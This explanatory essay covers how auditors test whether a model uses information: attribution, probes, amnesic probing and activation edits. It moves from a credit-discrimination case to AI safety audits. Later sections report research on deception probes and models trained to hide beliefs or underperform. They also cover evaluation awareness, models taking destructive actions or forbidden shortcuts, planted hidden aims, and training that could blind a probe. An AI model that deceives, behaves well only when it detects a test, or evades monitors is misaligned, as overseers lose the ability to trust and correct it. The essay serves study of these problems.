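In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's on the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs. The couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

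The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York. The regulator looked for disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, which is a neutral policy that produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind and reported that women and men "with equivalent credit characteristics had similar Apple Card application outcomes".

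The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. Each time, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The report did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

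Cickovic and Serafino use the case to show the limits of attribution methods. They write that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, but leave out the regulator's finding. The later federal penalties don't support the original complaint either. *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a notice from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, records that they concerned misleading information about device purchases and refunds.

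The New York finding rules out only the kinds of discrimination that its comparison could detect. The income-only loan model would pass a test of this kind, because it gives applicants with equal incomes equal scores whichever group they belong to, but it would still leave a gap of 2 points between the groups. The New York State Department of Financial Services says that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination, so a lender that considers nothing else can still pass on the effects of that history. It adds that its finding does not disprove unequal access to credit more generally.

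Outsiders can't easily check the analysis. The report omits the regression's variables and coefficients, as well as the difference between men's and women's average credit limits. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reproduces the department's reply to a 2022 request for the applicants' gender, race, age, income, credit scores and credit limits. The department said it could not find a record that contained all of these.

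### Can race or sex be a cause?

The total effect of 2 in the income-only example assumes that belonging to the group lowers people's income. If the group is a race or a sex, some scholars doubt that this assumption has a clear meaning. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argues that race is not, in an important sense, a causal variable, and that researchers are mistaken to interpret regression coefficients on race as causal effects. Holland and fellow statistician Donald Rubin are known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and no experimenter can assign people a race. Holland does think race can be used in causal research to show how the effects of other causes differ between groups.

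Woodward (2026) draws the milder conclusion in *Race as a Cause* that if nobody can manipulate a property, this is often a sign that causal claims about it are unclear or need disambiguating.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others reply that a cause does not have to be something people can change in practice. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives their example of the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it. On this view, an analyst can set race or sex to a chosen value inside a causal model and calculate the result.

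In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate school and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Pearl draws one path directly from sex to admission and another through the choice of department. He treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination and calculates it by holding the department fixed.

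Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagram itself. Separating the two arrows requires modularity, the assumption that each causal link could change without altering the others. They argue that this assumption treats sex as a physical trait that exists by itself and then produces social consequences, when many of those supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status. Holding them fixed removes some of what the auditor set out to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagramming what makes up a social group, then arguing openly about which ways of acting on that status are wrong.

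Other researchers look for the cause in what the decision-maker responds to, rather than in the person. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this approach. Greiner and Rubin study the effect of a person's perceived race. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and ask whether any of them leads to worse treatment. Weinberger looks at signals of race. All three versions fit the best-known hiring experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An auditor can run the same test on a hiring algorithm without deciding what race is, but the result applies only to the signals the auditor changed.

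Mossé and colleagues doubt that these proposals solve the problem, and offer one that keeps race itself as a cause. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson and also because it is red. Making an object red always means giving it a particular shade, but redness can still be a cause. On their account, race is similarly an abstraction from more specific natural and social attributes, and changing a person's race in the model means changing some of those. The analyst has to state which attributes make up race. That choice can change the verdict on whether discrimination occurred, and Mossé and colleagues accept that it requires moral judgement.

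*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) argues that both sides of the debate wrongly assume a causal effect must hold everything else equal. One experiment in France compared job applications from Senegalese Muslims and Senegalese Christians, so only religion varied. But the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither. Leavitt defines an "all-else-equal" effect, which gives both groups the same other traits, and a "within-race" effect, which lets each group keep its typical traits. Both are causal because each compares how the same decision-maker would respond to two different files.

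The choice between an all-else-equal effect and a within-race effect can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning that tested whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

The income-only lender shows what each position would allow an auditor to say.

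| Position | What an auditor could claim |
|---|---|
| Holland | Nothing about the effect of membership, but extra income lowers the risk score equally in both groups |
| Greiner and Rubin | The model does not perceive membership, so perceived membership has no effect |
| Sen and Wasow | The model penalises a component of membership, if low income is one |
| Pearl | The direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 2, if membership lowers income |
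| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | Membership has no separate effect to measure, and the auditor must argue whether scoring by income wrongs the group |
| Mossé and colleagues | Membership raises the score by 2 if income is part of what makes up the group, and by 0 if it is not and stays fixed |
| Leavitt | The effect is 0 with all else equal and 2 if incomes differ as they do between the groups |

Pearl's 2 requires evidence that group membership lowers income, while Leavitt's 2 compares the model's response to a typical file from each group, whatever caused the incomes to differ. If a model applies one formula to everyone, Leavitt's within-group effect equals the gap between the groups' average scores. It will therefore appear whenever a model uses an input whose average differs between groups, including inputs that a lender may lawfully use. To call the effect discrimination, an auditor also needs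 to argue that the lender should not let that input affect the decision.

The auditor can calculate both 0 and 2 exactly for this lender, so more data would not end the disagreement. The New York regulator's finding on the Apple Card resembles the 0 because it holds credit characteristics equal. The regulator also warned that credit histories reflect past discrimination, which is the kind of disadvantage the 2 measures.

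## Does a successful probe show that the model uses what was found?

Surrogates and Shapley scores relate a model's output to its inputs. A probe shows what an auditor can read from the numbers in between, the model's internal activations. To train one, the auditor collects labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe then computes

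p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and p is the estimated probability that the reply is dishonest. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a quicker method, which sets w to the average activations for one label minus the average for the other.

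The auditor tests the probe on examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share it gets right. Many studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Both measure how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property, without using the layers that turn those activations into an output.

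Suppose the income-only lender replaces its formula with a small network that has two internal units. Unit 1 holds income, unit 2 holds the employment gap, and the score is

f = −1 × (unit 1) + 0 × (unit 2)

As before, applicants with a gap have an income of 3 and all others have an income of 5. The auditor trains a probe for gaps on each unit, then sets each unit to its average value.

| | Unit 1 (income) | Unit 2 (gap) |
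|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on this unit | 100% | 100% |
| Score of an applicant with a gap | −3 | −3 |
| Score after setting this unit to its average | −4.6 | −3 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but only unit 1 affects the score. If unit 2 held the right value for only 90% of applicants, a probe on it would still be 90% accurate, and removing the unit would still not change the score.

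### Control tasks

Researchers first used probes widely to study what language models learn about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45. Because these tags were random, a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

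| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but could memorise almost anything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

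*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe that succeeds on random tags must have learned them itself. The paper's prompting method looked like the least selective probe by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but its other tests suggested that the method learned less on its own than the other probes did.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

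A successful probe is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A similar probe would succeed on the lender's idle unit, because that unit does hold the employment record.

### Information that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then probed both versions for tense, and repeated the experiment for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. The figures below are for one of their four architectures, and guessing would score 50%.

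| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from word embeddings, numerical representations of words carried over from earlier training on other text. When the models started with random embeddings instead, the accuracy of the probes for tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two versions. A probe on a fine-tuned model may therefore detect something left over from an earlier stage of training.

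In a simpler test, the models had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, as noise. Probes still detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, though these performed the task just as well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

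These experiments show that the models did not need the property, but the models may still have responded to it. For example, a model trained only on past-tense sentences might still behave differently when given a present-tense sentence.

A model's activations can also contain relevant information that doesn't reach its output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes language models whose activations encode the answer that the evidence supports, even though their yes-or-no replies don't express it. The paper counts an answer as encoded only if the probe is accurate, its reading reverses when the researchers reverse the causal direction in the question, and random directions in the activations do no better than chance.

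### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and deleted the directions it relied on from the activations. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

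h′ = h − (w·h)w

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Best guess | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random removal |
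|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries easily, yet BERT predicted words just as well after information about those boundaries was removed. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much less accurate. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy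 from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random information lowered it to 57.3%.

The figures for grammatical relations are much less informative, because the method deleted 738 directions and random deletion was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests with the original method, and in two of them random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion. They then tried two more precise methods, each of which deleted only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, while random deletion left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but deleting them lowers accuracy by between 7 and 15 points, not 87.

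Other researchers delete too little information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) criticises the common shortcut of deleting a single direction and treating unchanged behaviour as proof that the model doesn't need the information. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but the model can still use the second. In Jiang's experiments on small networks, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The remedy is to train such a probe before drawing any conclusion.

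Even completely removing a property can give an ambiguous result if that property is strongly correlated with another. To erase every trace of employment gaps from the lender's network, an auditor would have to erase income as well. Every applicant would then get the same score, although the network gives the gap a weight of zero. To guard against such mistakes, Elazar and colleagues give the model the true value of the property and retrain its later layers to see whether performance recovers. The lender's network would recover even though it never used the gap, because its retrained layers could work out income from the gap. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a related problem, that a probe gave some weight to features other than the intended one even in a setting designed to favour it.

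A weak probe result also does not rule out that the model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the activations for the image patches containing the objects affected the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations for those patches, but these activations no longer affected the answer.

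### Probes for deception and hidden behaviour

Safety researchers want to detect deception from a model's activations because a deceptive model's replies may look harmless. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) separated deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy on their best models, but did no better than chance on the smallest. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so the effect of deleting only one would be weak evidence of whether the model uses the information.

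*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes. Three had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on examples like those used in training, but on two new datasets combined, the best probe reached only 0.722. The best score was 0.992 on one of these datasets and 0.706 on the other. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies were word for word the same, and only the instructions before them differed. In the second, the deception was in the reply itself. A probe that had learned to recognise instructions to deceive would produce this pattern.

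*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on models trained to hide something. One kind of model treats the user as female, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics. The team checked that each model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief, then asked the model about it directly.

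The Apollo probe in the table reads activations during the model's reply, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that are correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
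|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still ranked a lie above an honest reply about three times in four, as measured by AUROC. Part of the problem is therefore the alarm threshold, which the team had set on ordinary text. An auditor with labelled examples of the new lies could reset the threshold, but auditors looking for an unknown hidden behaviour rarely have such examples.

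The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training. This suggests that the training itself, rather than the type of lie, weakened the signal. Another language model that read the written reasoning did better than either probe, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the original Apollo probe's threshold. The probe was reported to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies, but it caught 73.2% after the error was corrected.

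All these figures depend on correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, and a model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so that a false statement is sincere. A probe trained on such cases may detect role-play or obedience, and a test set built in the same way would not expose the mistake.

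There is also direct evidence that a truthfulness probe relies on mostly different features from the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists, so a feature's probe weight is a poor guide to its importance to the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that the weights of a sentiment probe on a small language model partly predicted which way changing a feature would move the output (a correlation of 0.41), but not by how much.

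### Probes for awareness of being tested

An audit would be misleading if the model behaved well only when it detected a test. Developers now report on this in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The card properly separates whether the distinction can be read from the model's representations from whether it affects the model's actions.

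*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in automated audits, the activations suggested awareness of a test that the model did not mention. There was no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, and the activations were unclear in 9.4%.

A probe's score depends on what the probe detects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A new probe, trained on data in which format did not correlate with context, reduced this error to 7.2%. The first probe had mostly learned to recognise the format of a test, but the activations also contained information about the context.

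*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed 35 open models, with a highest AUROC of 0.86. The best layer was typically just before the middle of the network. This fits the idea that models process cues about testing early, but the depth of a signal does not show whether later layers use it.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. If that conclusion came only from reading activations, it would not show that the model uses this information. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that Anthropic has also intervened on activations, repeating behavioural audits while inhibiting that model's representations of evaluation awareness.

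### When a marker is enough

A probe can be useful even if the model does not use what it detects, just as D-dimer helps doctors predict blood clots without causing them. Boxo and colleagues compare a deception probe to a car's "check engine" light. The light does not cause the fault, but it is useful as long as it comes on when something is wrong.

Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which the detector is one tool among several and helps even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than specifically to lying. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that the weak hope is plausible but that current methods are far from achieving the strong one.

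Suppose an overseer screens 100,000 replies, 100 of which are lies, with a probe that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. It catches 73 of the lies and raises 999 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alerts are real, but reading 1,072 flagged replies takes much less work than reading all 100,000. This use requires no claim about the model's inner workings, but the error rates measured in testing must hold for the replies being screened.

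If the balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the probe would catch just 5 of the 100 lies. The overseer would see 1,004 alerts instead of 1,072 and might not notice the change.

Changes in the population can break a marker even if the model stays the same. Suppose an overseer uses unit 2 of the lender's network to flag applicants who will get a high risk score, and this makes no mistakes on the current records. Then well-paid people who have taken a year off start to apply, with a gap and an income of 5. Unit 2 flags all of them, although the network gives them its lowest risk score, −5. A monitor on unit 1 still works, because the network calculates the score from that unit. An overseer who knows which unit the network uses can tell which changes in the applicants are harmless.

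Changing the model can also break a marker, as the Did-You-Lie probe's results on trained lies suggest. Retraining a lender's network might shift weight from unit 1 to another unit, so the lender would need to check the monitor on unit 1 again.

An auditor who knows which type of deception to look for can reduce the risk. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain comes from choosing probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that auditors can get much of it if they know the type in advance.

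The defence is weakest when someone acts on the marker itself. A drug that lowered D-dimer without dissolving the clot would improve the blood test result but leave the patient in danger. Smith and colleagues list training models to deceive less often as one possible use of deception detectors. But training that rewards a model for low probe scores can lower them either by reducing deception or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models against their detectors, so their results do not show how the probes would perform after such training.

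## Can experiments inside a model settle what it uses?

To test whether a model uses a property, amnesic probing deletes every direction from which a probe can read that property. Newer experiments edit much smaller parts of a model, sometimes a single number. They can show that a particular edit changes the output, but concluding that the model relies on the edited part in ordinary use is harder.

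### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have usually assumed that each number in a layer's activations mixes several unrelated concepts, although the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many of these numbers already make sense individually. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

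h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each entry aᵢ is a feature, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder until it can rebuild h accurately with only a few features active at a time.

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. A feature that responds to praise in film reviews might get the label "positive sentiment". Like a successful probe, these texts show what the feature correlates with, but not what it does to the output. The autoencoder's reconstruction also differs slightly from the original activations, so researchers who edit a feature should compare the result with an unedited reconstruction. Otherwise, they will count the autoencoder's errors as part of the effect.

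### Ways to edit an activation

The income-only lender's network computes f = −1 × (unit 1) + 0 × (unit 2), where unit 1 holds income and unit 2 holds the employment gap. One applicant has an employment gap, an income of 3 and a score of −3. An auditor could edit unit 1 for this applicant in several ways.

| Edit | New value of unit 1 | New score | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
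| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | +3 | What happens if the unit goes silent? |
| Mean ablation | 4.6 | −4.6 | −1.6 | What difference does this applicant's value make, compared with the average value? |
| Patching from an applicant without a gap | 5 | −5 | −2 | What would the score be with the other applicant's value? |
| Steering by +1 | 4 | −4 | −1 | Which way does the score move when the value rises? |

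The same edits to unit 2 leave the score at −3. For unit 1, zero ablation makes the applicant look riskier and mean ablation makes the applicant look safer, so an audit report that gives "the effect of ablating unit 1" has to state the replacement value. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse autoencoder feature, which is zero most of the time, but no applicant in these records has an income of zero.

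In a deeper network, later layers recompute their activations after the edit, so the measured change is the total effect through every route from the edited unit to the output. To isolate the direct route, the auditor must hold the later units at their original values.

Patching thousands of units one by one takes a lot of computing. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output:

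estimated change = (new value − old value) × slope at the old value

For the lender's network, the shortcut gives (5 − 3) × −1 = −2, which is correct because the network is linear. But if later layers turn an activation x into x(12 − x), the hump-shaped curve from before, the shortcut can fail. Patching x from 8 to 2 lowers the output by 12, from 32 to 20. The slope at 8 is −4, so the shortcut predicts an increase of 24. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the shortcut to list promising neurons, then measures the effects of actual edits. These measurements correct the estimates for the listed neurons, but the list may omit a neuron whose effect the shortcut badly underestimates.

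### Attribution scores and measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution scores predict the results of real edits. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and one-sentence film reviews with positive or negative labels. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features. They trained two probes to classify the reviews from these features. The first, a logistic regression, was right 76% of the time, and the second, a small neural network, 74%.

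Xie and Al-Moubayed then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's output using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies the feature's distance from its average by the slope of the output at the feature's actual value. Next, they steered 116 features one at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured how much each edit shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

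For the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
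| Logistic regression | All three methods (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

No attribution method had a correlation with direction that differed reliably from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention.

The figures are low partly because the scores explain the probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2's later layers, which the probe bypasses. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still predict those effects badly if the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features.

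The poor results on direction also have a statistical cause. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 reviews. For logistic regression, that average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and its mean activation in 100 baseline reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly arbitrary.

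Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they correlate only weakly with the direction of the effect. Among features active in a given sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores were better at predicting the size of the effect in the neural network (0.37 against 0.08).

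Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known answer. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added "it was" plus a sentiment word to neutral ones. A good method should rank the features whose activations changed above randomly chosen features. SHAP did so for insertions, with an AUROC of 0.792, but was barely better than chance for deletions, at 0.520. The deletions did affect the model, since GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction after 77% of them.

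Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest, as one explanation, that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They warn auditors not to take a failed ablation as proof that no feature carries the effect. Position may also matter, because the inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the point where the team read the activations, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere.

These results cover one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one simple task. The team also used one measure to choose the steering strength and a different one to evaluate the effects. Attribution scores might do better or worse in a larger model.

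### Audits that edit a model

Developers of frontier models use similar edits to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes an experiment that inhibits evaluation awareness, and Anthropic repeated it on later models. It found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

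The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent model, reports that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts and a judge scored them, so the 43% rests on a reading of the activations, not on a measured change in behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on what the model does.

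Editing the prompt can provide such an estimate without access to activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which one extra line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one test environment. It shows the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model suspecting one by itself.

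Amplifying a feature can have the opposite effect to what an overseer might expect from its label. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and reports that steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. The researchers had derived the steering directions from stories about characters who felt each emotion.

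Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, give exact figures for suppression, though for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not frontier ones. They wanted to avoid interpreting a new set of features for every new model. Their reference feature atlas is a single sparse dictionary that they train on four models together. To audit a fifth, they run the same text through all five and fit a linear decoder D, which rebuilds the new model's activations h from the atlas features z. The remainder,

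r = h − Dz

is the part that the reference models do not account for. A second autoencoder splits it into features.

Wu and Che planted three hidden aims in copies of the Mistral and Qwen models: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and arguing for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In every case, the planted aim ranked first among the features of the remainder. On Mistral, an ordinary autoencoder ranked it twelfth at best. Suppressing six directions from the remainder while the models wrote answers cut the share expressing the aim from 100% to 0%.

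That result does not establish that the edit affected only the planted aims. The models never mentioned those aims on the control questions even before the edit, so these controls could not show whether the edit damaged answers in general. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic, and generic answers would not promote a dessert brand either.

They also found features outside the atlas in the original Qwen model. Suppressing a group of political features reduced refusals on political questions from 100% to 64%. On social issues, it cut the share of answers that stressed law and order over individual rights from 100% to 42%. Qwen's answers to another 100 questions on subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed. This suggests that it could still do unrelated tasks, but does not show whether a different edit of the same strength would also have changed its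 political answers.

In the atlas, amplifying features that the four reference models shared also raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, without causing any refusals of 100 harmless requests.

An atlas shows only what is unusual relative to its reference models. If all four stressed law and order in the same way, that habit would count as normal and would not appear in the remainder.

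### Activations that never occur

An edit can push a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Yavuz gives an example using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by which the model preferred the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions.

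Replacing these neurons' values with those from other capital questions left the answers almost unchanged. This is evidence against the conclusion an auditor might draw, that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals. The neurons typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so they supplied a nearly constant signal on which the answer depended. The comparison with random neurons did not reveal this, and a control that used realistic replacement values was needed.

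Patching inserts only values that occur, but it can combine them in ways that do not occur, such as a gap with an income of 5. Marginal Shapley values can also create such combinations.

A steering vector's average effect can hide many cases in which the output moves the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of such cases. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that a direction can line up with positive examples of a concept and still need its sign reversed to steer the model toward that concept. A direction that detects honesty might therefore make a model less honest when an auditor adds it to the model's activations.

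Choosing a control is also difficult. The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method of suppressing evaluation awareness on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario that tests for blackmail. Discussing the replication, gentic.news warns that an unrelated direction, such as one about shelf placement, is not a neutral control if steering with it changes the blackmail rate as much as steering with a direction about evaluations. In that case, the apparent effect of suppressing awareness could also come from disturbing the model in general.

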